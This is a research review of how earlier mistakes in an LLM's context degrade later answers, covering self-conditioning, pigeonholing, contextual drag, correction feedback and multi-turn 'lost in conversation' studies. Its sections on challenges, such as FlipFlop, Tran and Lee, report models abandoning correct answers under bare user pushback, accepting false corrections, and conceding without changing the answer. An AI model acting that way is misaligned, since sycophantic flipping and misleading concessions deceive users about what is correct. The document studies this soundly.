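Larger models handled long tasks better but still showed self-conditioning. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, open models with more than 200 billion parameters each, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell steadily as the researchers added errors to it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at producing the most likely continuation of a text, and a text with many wrong totals is likely to continue with another one. This would fit Yan and colleagues' finding that repetition affects larger models more strongly.

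Copying earlier answers is unlikely to explain these results, because the right total usually differs from turn to turn and an old answer is seldom useful. The tendency to get sums wrong seems to carry over instead. When a user moves on to new questions, an earlier error could therefore lower the quality of later answers without reappearing in them.

In the two-state chain, the experiment shows that the chance of going off track rises with the share of errors in the context. It doesn't measure the chance of getting back on track, because it scores a turn as correct when the model adds correctly to the previous total, even if that total, and therefore the new one, is wrong.

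### Why Qwen3 stopped self-conditioning when it reasoned

Sinha and colleagues also ran the Qwen3 models with reasoning ("thinking") enabled, and self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same no matter how many of the earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were.

The researchers offer two possible explanations. Qwen3's developers trained the thinking mode with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task and may make it less likely to continue whatever pattern it finds. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may have approached each turn more independently. The researchers read the reasoning and found that it did not refer back to the model's earlier answers.

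A model loses little by ignoring its earlier answers in this task, because the dictionary and all of the user's words are still in the context and the model can work out the total from them. In a long debugging session, the earlier replies may contain results that the model needs. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a reasoning model can use the good parts of its history while ignoring the bad ones.

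Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not prevent self-conditioning, in which errors in a model's history make later errors more likely. Gemma 3 models still self-conditioned when the researchers filled the history with computer-generated working. When the earlier turns showed only answers, models that had been reasoning stopped writing out their working, even though the instructions asked for it. This is also a form of self-conditioning, because the models were imitating the format of their own history.

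Other remedies had mixed results. The researchers told models to check their previous total before each new turn. This helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checks filled the context and accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context improved accuracy. That works for a running sum because the next total depends only on the last total and the new word, but many conversations need information from much earlier turns.

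To see whether self-conditioning also happens in more realistic work, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resembled self-conditioning. This is weak evidence, as the researchers partly acknowledge, because a reader of the transcript often can't tell whether an agent repeated an error because of its history or because the task was too hard.

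### Asking the same question again

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, come closer to measuring the return rate. They call it "pigeonholing" when the context steers a model toward a narrow set of answers. In their basic test, the transcript contains one or more exchanges in which a user asks the same question and the model answers it wrongly. The user then asks the question again, without anyone having said that the earlier answers were wrong. A correct reply is therefore an unaided return after a known number of errors.

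The study covers 10 models and 10 tasks. Three are commercial models that newer ones have since replaced: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On programming problems, five earlier mistakes cut their accuracy by 36% on average, and a wrong solution suggested by the user cut it by 45%. For each model, the researchers chose 50 problems that it had failed on its first try, so the results apply to problems near the limit of the model's ability, where users are most likely to see errors. They may overstate the effect on easier problems.

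The three models differed widely on a set of 43 geometry problems. After two planted mistakes, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 46% to 17% and Gemini's from 65% to 38%, but Claude's fell only from 85% to 79%. Gemini could use up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning before it answered, so reasoning did not protect it as it did Qwen3. This may be because a running sum has no old answer worth copying, while these conversations already contained an answer to the user's question. The limit on Gemini's reasoning may also have mattered.

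For three small open models, Nam and colleagues varied the number of earlier mistakes across six multiple-choice benchmarks. Average accuracy fell as follows:

| Model | No mistakes | One | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41% | 24% | 22% | 19% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 58% | 48% | 45% | 41% | 38% |
| Qwen3 4B | 65% | 59% | 55% | 52% | 49% |

The models lost 10% to 42% of their starting accuracy after one mistake and 24% to 62% after five. Gemma 2 2B lost about twice as much accuracy from the first mistake as from the next four combined. Correcting a model promptly can't prevent the loss from the first mistake, but it may prevent later losses.

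These averages combine very different results across subjects. On ARC, which tests school science, Qwen3 4B scored 97% with no mistakes in its context and 95% with five. On GPQA, which tests graduate-level science, its score fell from 41% to 15%. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%, and a score below that means something was drawing the model toward wrong answers.

When the models answered wrongly, they chose the planted answer more often than chance would predict. Nam and colleagues checked how often the wrong answers of seven open models on GPQA matched the planted one, which they had picked at random from the wrong options. If the models had chosen among the three wrong options at random, a third of their errors would have matched. The share was between 45% and 87% after two planted mistakes and between 75% and 99% after ten. The answers also became less varied.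 After ten planted mistakes, Gemma 2 9B gave the same answer to each question on all 50 attempts, so regenerating its reply within the same conversation would be pointless.

Nam and colleagues report that a model's initial accuracy on a problem does little to predict whether it will withstand errors. Their figures support this for GPT-4.1 and for many of the tests on open models, but not for Claude and Gemini on the geometry problems, where the correlation between accuracy with and without planted errors was between 0.52 and 0.74. These models were more likely to get a problem right after errors if they solved it reliably without them.

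The same pull affects answers that aren't errors. Nam and colleagues asked the three commercial models to answer yes or no to 56 contested claims, such as whether employers should be allowed to monitor their staff. Without any planted answer, fewer than 5% of replies departed from the model's usual stance. This rose to 28% when the researchers planted text showing the model giving the opposite answer twice, but only to 18% when the user professed the opposite view instead.

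Earlier replies can also make later ones less varied. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each question in a set from real users. Gemini gave about 49 different responses on average with an empty history, but only 8 when one of its responses already appeared five times in the context. Claude's average fell from 42 to 18, while GPT-4.1's barely changed. In a small test with five programming problems, the researchers planted correct but unusual solutions. On three of them, Claude then produced the same solution 50 times. A user who wants a fresh idea may therefore do better in a new conversation, even if nothing in the old one was wrong.

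These experiments probably exaggerate the effect of an ordinary mistake. The transcripts repeat the same question and the same wrong answer, which makes the answer easy to copy, and a real user would usually object. The model might also never have given many of the planted answers itself. The researchers generally used the model's own most common mistake on the programming and geometry problems, but they picked a wrong option at random on the multiple-choice benchmarks. A real error is more likely to occur on a question that the model finds difficult, where it is less able to work out the right answer.

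### When the return rate falls with each error

If each further error makes a return less likely, some conversations may never come back, even though a return is possible on every turn. Suppose an off-track conversation has a 30% chance of returning on the next turn, and that this chance halves with each further error, to 15%, 7.5% and so on. The share that never returns is

$$\prod_{k=0}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{0.3}{2^k}\right) = 0.70 \times 0.85 \times 0.925 \times \cdots \approx 0.51.$$

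If a derailed conversation's chance of returning starts at 30% and halves each turn, about 51% of such conversations never get back on track, although each could have returned at any turn. If the chance stayed at 30%, only 3% would still be off track after ten turns, and eventually all would return. The outcomes differ because the halving chances add up to only 60% over an endless conversation, while constant chances add up without limit. If the chance stops falling at any level above zero, every conversation eventually returns, but it may take a long time.

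| Return rate | Still off track after 10 turns | Still off track after 40 turns | Never returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 30% | 3% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| Halves until it reaches 5% | 38% | 8% | 0% |
| Keeps halving | 51% | 51% | 51% |

If the return rate halves each turn, most recoveries happen early. Of the conversations that ever return, 83% do so within two turns. Of those still off track after two turns, only 14% ever return. That would look much like a return rate of zero to a user, and restarting would be worthwhile if it restored the original odds.

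Nam and colleagues ran a small test with genuine errors, in which models answered a question up to three times with their own earlier attempts in the context and no feedback. Qwen3 4B got 86 of the 198 GPQA questions right on the first attempt, 101 within two attempts and 107 within three. Assuming that a question counts as solved once any attempt succeeds, which would explain why the scores never fall, the model solved 15 of the 112 remaining questions (13%) on the second attempt and 6 of the remaining 97 (6%) on the third. The rate roughly halved, but some of the fall probably comes from the easier questions dropping out first.

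The experiments with planted errors avoid this problem, because the model faces the same questions however many mistakes are planted. In these experiments, accuracy usually declined more gradually. Qwen3 4B's average accuracy fell from 59% after one mistake to 49% after five. If it had halved with each additional mistake, it would have dropped below 4%. But on MotiveBench, a test of reasoning about people's motives, Gemma 2 2B's accuracy fell from 38% with no mistakes to 0.3% after one and zero after five. The model almost never recovered without help on this test, even after a single mistake.

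## What happens when the model is told it is wrong

Nobody objected to the planted mistakes in Nam and colleagues' experiments, so the models may have repeated them only because nothing in the conversation marked them as wrong. Users who notice an error usually say so. If the lack of an objection were the only problem, telling the model it was wrong would restore its accuracy to the level of a fresh conversation.

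### Solving a problem after reading a failed attempt

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave reasoning models a problem along with one or two failed solutions. They told the models to check each draft step by step, stop at the first fatal mistake, declare the draft correct or incorrect, and then write a full solution. They compared the results with the models' performance on the same problems without the failed solutions. They call the drop in performance contextual drag, in which a failed attempt in the context pulls new answers toward a similar error.

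The researchers tested 11 models on eight tasks: four problem sets from the math contests AIME and HMMT, the science test GPQA, the general knowledge test MMLU-Redux, a code reasoning test, and a number puzzle. To save money, they ran GPT-5 and two Gemini models only on the contest problems. For each task, the failed drafts came from the three open models with the best clean-slate scores. The researchers kept only problems on which those three had produced at least two right and two wrong answers. Each model then answered each problem 16 times.

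The losses varied widely. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, fell from 51.9% to 17.5% accuracy on ten problems from AIME 2024 with one failed draft. GPT-5 fell from 87.5% to 81.7% on 13 problems from AIME 2025, which is 12 fewer right answers out of 208. Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4% on 21 problems from HMMT 2025 with no draft or one draft, and 98.2% with two. Most open models lost 10 to 20 points on the contest problems. On 569 hard questions from MMLU-Redux, all eight open models lost 23 to 36 points after a single draft.

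Repeated attempts did not make up for the effect of a failed draft. GPT-OSS-20B solved 83% of the AIME 2024 problems at least once in five attempts when it had no draft, but only 40% when it was given a failed one. Its accuracy fell as it repeatedly revised its own latest answer, while taking the most common answer among independent attempts steadily raised accuracy.

However, about two-thirds of GPT-OSS-20B's loss depended on the instruction to check the draft. When Cheng and colleagues removed that instruction, the model's score on the AIME 2024 problems rose from 17.5% to 41.3%. Removing it made little difference to Qwen3-32B, which scored 65.0% with no draft, 41.3% with a draft to check, and 43.8% with a draft but no instruction to check it. Qwen3-32B's results are therefore better evidence of how a failed attempt itself can affect a model.

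Selecting hard problems probably makes the effect look larger than it would be on ordinary questions. The drafts came from a fixed set of models, so most of the models were reading another model's mistake. The draft was also part of the prompt rather than an earlier reply in a conversation, and a model might trust its own earlier reply either more or less than a draft of unknown origin.

### How new answers resemble the failed one

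Cheng and colleagues used a number puzzle called the Game of 24 to measure how much of a failed draft survives in the next answer. The player gets four whole numbers from 1 to 13 and must use each one once, with the four basic operations, to make 24. For example, if the numbers are 2, 3, 4 and 6, a failed draft might be (6 × 4) + (3 − 2), which makes 25.

Every such expression corresponds to a tree, with numbers at the tips and operations at the forks. Tree edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabelings that turn one tree into another. The solution (6 × 4) × (3 − 2) is one relabeling away from the draft, while 6 × 3 + 4 + 2 is several edits away.

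The researchers measured how far each draft was from the answers the model wrote with and without reading it. The answers written after reading the draft were closer to it. The prompt had allowed models to reuse sound ideas, but the difference remained when the researchers removed that permission.

A model that stays close to a failed draft can still be correct, as in the first solution above, but it is less likely to find a solution that needs a different route. This fits the results on the puzzle, where Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 78% to 43% with one draft and to 25% with two.

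Agents that search for information similarly tend to persist with a failing strategy. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents that had dead-end searches in their history with agents that had neutral documents there instead. The dead ends made a change of strategy less likely in eight of the nine models that ran in every condition. The drop was 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points in seven of those models and larger in the eighth. Because the comparison agents also had a history, a long history alone would not explain the drop.

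### Labeling the draft as wrong

Next, Cheng and colleagues changed the prompt to state repeatedly, in capital letters, that the draft's final answer was incorrect, and to warn the model not to copy it. They tested six open models, including two from Nvidia's Nemotron family. The table gives accuracy on the hard subsets of AIME 2024 (10 problems) and GPQA (132 questions).

| Model | AIME, no draft | AIME, failed draft | AIME, labeled wrong | GPQA, no draft | GPQA, failed draft | GPQA, labeled wrong |
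|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66% | 44% | 25% | 58% | 36% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 18% | 18% | 47% | 17% | 32% |
| Nemotron-32B | 84% | 68% | 77% | 67% | 49% | 65% |
| Nemotron-7B | 68% | 53% | 61% | 52% | 35% | 50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65% | 41% | 49% | 58% | 34% | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56% | 31% | 42% | 48% | 27% | 38% |

Labeling the draft as wrong brought partial recovery in most cases. Over the four sets of contest problems, the Nemotron and Qwen3 models regained about half of the accuracy they had lost. The two GPT-OSS models did worse on average with the label than without it, but the prompt still told them to check the draft, and that instruction seems to hurt them by itself.

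On MMLU-Redux, five of the six models did better when given a draft labeled wrong than in the clean-slate test, where they had no draft. Nemotron-32B scored 80.3% instead of 67.2%. This doesn't show full recovery, because the label rules out one of the four options, which the clean-slate test doesn't do. Ruling out one answer helps very little on AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. GPQA questions also have four options, yet every model still fell short of its clean-slate score.

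A model might do better if it finds the mistake itself than if a label points it out. Cheng and colleagues took the attempts with unlabeled drafts and kept only those in which the model had correctly declared the draft wrong. On AIME 2024, Nemotron-32B scored 93.3% on these attempts, compared with 83.8% from a clean slate, but GPT-OSS-20B scored 28.5%, compared with 51.9%. This selection favors high scores, because a model that spots the mistake has probably understood the problem better on that attempt. Nemotron's result therefore doesn't prove that the failed draft helped. GPT-OSS-20B's result is stronger evidence that the draft hurt, because its score stayed low despite the selection. On the Game of 24, however, GPT-OSS-20B matched its clean-slate accuracy once it had rejected the draft.

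### Why reasoning helped with running sums but not here

Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3's thinking mode removed self-conditioning, the tendency to err more often after earlier errors. Cheng and colleagues also ran Qwen3 with thinking on, but it lost more than 20 points on AIME 2024. Both teams removed the hidden reasoning behind the earlier answers, so neither the choice of model nor leftover reasoning can explain the difference.

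The difference between the tasks is a more likely explanation. In the running sum, each step is easy and the model can safely ignore its earlier answers. In the contest problems, the draft is an attempt at the same question the model has to answer, and it lays out a plausible route to a solution. The model solves these problems only some of the time without help, so it is less able to reject a persuasive wrong argument than a wrong total.

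The models also used the earlier text differently. Qwen3 didn't refer back to its earlier answers when reasoning about the sums, but Cheng and colleagues' prompt directed the model to the draft. The instruction to check can't be the main reason for the poor performance, since Qwen3-32B did almost as badly without it, although even the shorter prompt asked the model to consider the draft.

Reasoning probably protects users better when they move on to a new, self-contained question than when they ask for another attempt at the same problem. This is an inference from comparing the two studies, since neither varied these factors one at a time.

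### Finding an error and fixing it

Early results on whether models can correct themselves were discouraging. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that models of the time did not improve their reasoning by reviewing their own answers without outside feedback. It cited other work in which the results of running a program, or tools such as search engines and calculators, did help models revise their answers.

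One possible reason is that models can correct errors but not find them. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) tested the two abilities separately and reached that conclusion. If this holds generally, a user could get most of the benefit of a correction by pointing to the faulty step.

The models in *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) struggled to find the first mistake in a math solution even when they could see a correct one. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that three models made worse corrections when told where their error was. This complicates the 2023 result on location hints but does not strictly contradict it, because Li tested different models and the math problems may have differed in kind.

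Li also reports that a weaker model, GPT-3.5, corrected 26.8% of its own errors without feedback, while a stronger model from DeepSeek corrected only 16.7%. He suggests that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, which is plausible because a strong model solves the easy problems and fails only on hard ones. But the difference could easily be chance, because the DeepSeek model got 94% of 500 problems right, which leaves only about 30 errors, of which it corrected about five.

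More recent models do gain something from reviewing their answers. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found improvements without outside feedback, most consistently on tasks where the answer is easy to check, such as those with explicit constraints. Some weaker models couldn't solve the task well enough to revise usefully. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a broader comparison, found that self-correction methods can raise accuracy, but that reasoning models gain little from them and take much longer. These models may already do most of the useful checking before they answer.

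The general claim that models can't correct themselves is therefore out of date, but a model reviewing its own work may still lack the information that would reveal the error. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models revised flawed replies with and without the user's complaint. On replies from real conversations, a large model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the complaint and 89% with it. For a small model, the figures were 26% and 53%. A user knows things that the model can't work out from the transcript, such as what the request was for.

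### What the correction contains

A user can tell a model only that its answer is wrong, or can also explain the error. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two over up to ten rounds of correction. In one condition, the model received only "The answer is wrong!" after each failed attempt. In another, GPT-4.1 mini explained which step was wrong and how to proceed. GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answer and sometimes a full solution, but a filter hid the final answer from the model being corrected.

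The explanations helped much more than the bare verdict. On AIME 2024, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick scored 73.3% with explanations, 26.7 points higher than with the verdict alone, or eight more of the 30 problems. On GPQA, the difference was 10.6 points.

Even so, no model made full use of the feedback. Jiang and colleagues estimated how well each model would do if it used everything it was told, and on AIME the best models remained 15% to 25% below that level after ten rounds. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did too, even with extended thinking. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two wrong options after being corrected, even though a model that never repeated an answer would solve any four-option question by its fourth attempt.

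Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. This roughly fits Anthropic's advice to start again after two failed corrections, but progress may also have slowed because only the hardest problems were left. The study didn't include restarted conversations, so it doesn't show whether a restart would have done better.

For simple facts, what matters most is whether the user supplies the answer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 200 trivia questions. It got 119 right and 81 wrong. Tran then continued every conversation with different second messages and counted how the answers changed:

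| Second message | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Says the answer is wrong | 12 | 71 |
| Says it is wrong and gives the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| Gives the right answer only | 57 | 10 |
| Gives a plausible wrong answer only | 1 | 77 |

When told only that its answer was wrong, the model corrected 15% of its wrong answers and abandoned 60% of its right ones. Giving it the right answer worked nearly as well without also saying that it was wrong. Most of the cases where the model seemed to lose a right answer after an accurate correction were scoring errors. The model also readily accepted false corrections, so its acceptance of a true one is weak evidence that it had recognized its mistake.

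Tran also reopened the 81 questions in fresh chats, and the model got none of them right. This is weak evidence against restarting, because Tran had set the model always to choose the most likely next token, so asking the same question with the same settings was almost bound to produce the same answer. The model probably lacked these facts, in which case it needed information rather than a clean context. Across four models, adding a sentence retrieved from a document repaired 67% to 76% of the persistent errors when the sentence contained the answer and at most 12% when it didn't.

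Programmers often give the model test output too, such as error messages, but it doesn't always help. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined small models after a failed tool call (a request to an outside program). The faulty call was never the model's most likely next action before the failure, but in a large share of cases it became the most likely one once the failure was in its context. The correct call also became more likely, but by less. The record of the failure includes the text of the failed call, so a model that tends to copy from its context can repeat the call despite the error message.

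### When the first answer was right

Users are sometimes wrong when they object. *Are You Sure?* (2023) ran the FlipFlop experiment, in which a user challenges the model's answer without giving a reason. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average. They were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but they started with enough right answers that accuracy still fell by 17%.

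Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a simple rule for when a challenge helps. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right at first, $c$ the share of wrong answers that the challenge repairs, and $k$ the share of right answers that the model abandons. Accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k,$$

so the challenge helps only if $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$. For the bare objection in Tran's experiment, this threshold is about 20%. A user would have to expect at least four out of five answers to be wrong before objecting to all of them became worthwhile. The calculation is different for a user who knows that a particular answer is wrong, because there is then no right answer to lose.

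Lee found that models corrected themselves more often when they could write more before answering. He asked small open models multiple-choice questions, then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B could write up to 96 tokens before its final answer, it corrected 12% of its wrong answers, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43%, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points, although it also abandoned 14% of its right answers. At these rates, the challenge improves accuracy only if fewer than 76% of the model's initial answers were right.

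The challenge may account for little of that gain. Lee had the model give its first answer without writing out any reasoning, so the longer reply was its first chance to reason. Lee did not run the fair comparison, a fresh conversation in which the model could write 1,024 tokens before answering.

In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), OpenAI's o3-mini almost never changed its answer after a challenge, while Meta's Llama 3.1 changed its answers most often. Reasoning step by step helped some models and made little difference to others. But the test counts every change as a failure, even from a wrong answer to a right one, so a model could get a perfect score by never changing its answer.

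A model can also agree with the user without changing its answer. In Lee's test, OLMo-2 7B, an open model, began 80% of its longer replies with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize", yet it abandoned only 20% of its right answers. An apology is therefore a poor guide to whether the model has changed its answer. Reasoning models can fail differently. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) found that, under eight turns of pressure, their most common failure was to keep reasoning correctly to the right option and then state a wrong one.

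The user therefore has to check the answer itself, and preferably also a later answer that depends on it, such as the one about the connection in the train example.

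## Early assumptions when a task is explained over several turns

In the experiments described so far, the model had the whole question before it made its first mistake. But users often start with a vague request and add details as they think of them. A model that answers too soon has to guess the missing details, and its guesses stay in the context after the user supplies the real ones.

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this reduces accuracy. It concluded that models that take a wrong turn "get lost and do not recover", which comes close to the strong form of the advice to start again. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

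### How the researchers split up an instruction

Laban and colleagues took about 600 instructions from existing tests and split each into short pieces. A language model proposed the pieces and the researchers edited them by hand. The first piece states the general aim, and each later piece adds one detail.

In one math problem, the user first asks for the total calories in Andrew's pastries. Over five later messages, the user adds that Andrew made 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins, that a mini pastry has a third of the calories of a normal one, and that a normal roll has 600 calories and a normal muffin 450. The answer is 200 × 200 + 300 × 150 = 85,000 calories.

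Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, replied to the first message by inventing four pastries, including a "Hazelnut Tiramisu Pastry Strip", and estimating their calories. When the user mentioned the mini pastries' calories, the model recalculated the figures for its invented pastries. It correctly worked out 40,000 calories for the rolls on the fifth turn and 45,000 for the muffins on the sixth. It then gave 45,000 as its answer, although it only had to add the two numbers already in its context.

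Another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, played the user. On each turn it revealed at most one piece of the task, choosing the one that best fitted the conversation and rewording it. Its prompt described the user as lazy and included instructions to be brief and not to ask questions. Nobody told the tested models that more details would follow.

Software scored every complete answer a model attempted, and each conversation received the score of its best attempt. This favors conversations over single messages, which allow only one attempt. The conversation ended as soon as an answer was right or the user had nothing left to reveal. A model usually had only one reply that could use all the information, so these conversations can't show whether it would have recovered with more replies.

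For comparison, the researchers sent each model the original instruction in a single message. In a third condition, they put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list, to check whether splitting and rewording the instruction had lost any information.

### How much the models lost

The study covered 15 models and six tasks, with ten runs of each instruction in each condition, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations. If $S_1, \ldots, S_N$ are a model's scores from 0 to 100 on repeated runs of one instruction, the three measures are

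$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i, \qquad A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S).$$

$P$ is average performance. $A$, or aptitude, is how well the model does in its better runs. $U$, or unreliability, is the gap between its better and worse runs. The researchers average each measure over all instructions.

Two models with the same average can differ greatly in aptitude and unreliability. A model that solves each problem in six of ten runs has an average of 60, an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. A model that always solves six of ten problems and never the other four also has an average of 60, but its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is zero. Retrying a failed problem would often work with the first model but never with the second.

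The table gives average performance over all the models that ran each task. The first four tasks have right or wrong answers, while the last two are scored on a scale of quality.

| Task | Original instruction | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python programs | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Writing database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Writing commands for other software | 90 | 89 | 51 |
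| Math word problems | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Captions for tables | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summaries of documents | 22 | 21 | 14 |

Across models and tasks, explaining a task over several turns lowered scores by 39% on average. The paper's introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%, but the scores in its detailed results are lower. On the four tasks with right or wrong answers, the average fell from 84% to 49%.

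Models kept 95.1% of their original score when they received all the pieces in one message. A high figure was expected, because the researchers had already discarded instructions for which scores fell by more than a fifth in this form. It still shows that the pieces contained nearly everything the models needed.

Aptitude fell by about 15%, while unreliability rose by 112%. For GPT-4.1, aptitude fell from 82 to 71 and unreliability rose from 14 to 47. Part of this rise comes from how the researchers measured unreliability. When answers are either right or wrong, unreliability on an instruction is 100 if the model has at least two successes and two failures in ten runs, and close to zero if nearly all runs end the same way. A model whose average falls from 90 to 50 will therefore look much less reliable unless it starts failing some instructions every time. The small fall in aptitude is more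 informative because it means models could still solve most of these problems in their better runs.

Making the models less random did not solve the problem. At the lowest randomness setting, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 when it received the original instruction in one message, but it stayed at about 30 in conversations. Small differences in an early reply can change the replies that follow.

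The loss also occurs in short conversations. The researchers took 31 complex instructions and split each into one to eight pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 with one piece to 49 with two and 71 with eight. More than half of the increase came from the first split, much more than if each turn had added the same risk.

### What went wrong in the conversations

Laban and colleagues identify four likely causes: answering too early, building on old answers, neglecting the middle of the conversation, and writing too much.

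On the programming and math tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. The scoring rule may exaggerate this difference, because a conversation stops once an answer is right, so a successful first attempt always comes on the last turn. If the researchers measured progress against the actual length of each conversation, they would have counted all of these as late attempts.

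They also tried to prevent early answers by telling GPT-4o in its system prompt that the user might leave out details and that it could ask for clarification. Its average score on the four tasks with right or wrong answers rose only from 59.1 to 60.2.

The researchers found that answers grew longer with each attempt, which they took as evidence that models build on their old answers. By the end of a conversation, answers were 20% to 300% longer than answers to a single message. Even the correct programs averaged 850 characters, compared with 668 for correct programs written from the original instruction. The models were probably patching their earlier drafts and leaving in parts that rested on wrong guesses. This resembles the contextual drag that Cheng and colleagues measured.

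In the summary task, the user supplied two new documents per turn and the model had to cite its sources, so the citations show which turns the models used most. In summaries written on the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents from that turn and 13% to documents from the first turn, but only 8% each to those from the second and third. Models may be similarly prone to overlook a requirement that a user mentions in the middle of a conversation.

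The researchers studied the effect of long replies by comparing runs in which the same model worked on the same instruction. On five of the six tasks, runs with the shortest replies scored higher than those with the longest. In programming, the scores were 55.3 and 42.5. They suggest that long replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with the user's requirements. But a model may also write more because the conversation has already gone wrong. The two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote replies about a third longer than the other models did and lost about as much accuracy as they did.

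### Two ways of repeating the instructions

The researchers tested two remedies, RECAP and SNOWBALL, on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, using the four tasks with right or wrong answers. In RECAP, the user ends the conversation by saying that the earlier answers were wrong, restating every piece of the task and asking the model to try again. In SNOWBALL, the user repeats all the earlier pieces each time they add a new one.

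| Model | Original instruction | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns | SNOWBALL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

RECAP and SNOWBALL both helped, but neither brought the models back to their single-message scores. Measured against scores with the original instruction, RECAP recovered 44% of GPT-4o-mini's loss and 52% of GPT-4o's. SNOWBALL recovered 31% and 18%, respectively.

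SNOWBALL is a preventive measure, because the repetition starts before the model has had much chance to go wrong. Its last message contains the whole instruction, yet GPT-4o scored 25.6 points lower than when it received all the pieces in a single message. Details being spread across turns therefore can't explain the remaining gap. The most likely explanation is the earlier conversation, including the model's own replies.

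RECAP is the better test of recovery because it comes after the model has failed. GPT-4o failed in 40.9% of the ordinary conversations, and the recap raised its score by 17.5 points. If all the successful conversations stayed successful, the recap corrected about 43% of the failures. The same calculation gives about 32% for GPT-4o-mini.

Starting a new conversation would have fixed more of the failures. GPT-4o failed only 9.1% of the time when it received all the pieces in one message. Even if it had also failed every one of those problems in conversation, a fresh attempt would have succeeded in at least 78% of the failed cases. The same calculation gives at least 69% for GPT-4o-mini. This supports the researchers' advice to gather the details into one message and open a new conversation.

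The recap therefore brought partial recovery at best. Even that isn't certain, because some of the gain may come from giving the model another try, and the researchers didn't compare the recap with a neutral message that did the same. They also ended the conversation after the recap, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether recovery lasts.

The claim that models "do not recover" is still too strong. Outside the programming and math tasks, the models usually attempted a complete answer in their first reply, before they had the details. Yet they eventually reached the right answer in 36% of the conversations about database queries and 51% of those about software commands. A few first attempts may have been right by luck, but many of the successful conversations must have started with a wrong answer.

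### Results with newer models

Laban's team later repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss in accuracy fell from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on the Python task.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested five models on the same six tasks. When the task was explained over a conversation instead of in the original instruction, scores fell by 13.7 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for the small open model Qwen3-14B. Two of the newer models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B, lost more points than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

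These figures are not directly comparable with the original ones, because Li and colleagues used the lowest randomness setting and scored only the last answer. GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original study and fewer in the new setup. A smaller loss in a later study is therefore weak evidence that models have improved, unless that study also tested an old model.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports larger losses on the four tasks with right or wrong answers. GPT-5.2's average score fell from about 91% to 48.5%, and that of the reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking fell from 94.7% to 60.8%. The researchers gave the pieces of each instruction in a logical order, so a confusing order is unlikely to be the cause. These averages leave out captions and summaries, where models have fewer points to lose because they score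 poorly even with the original instruction.

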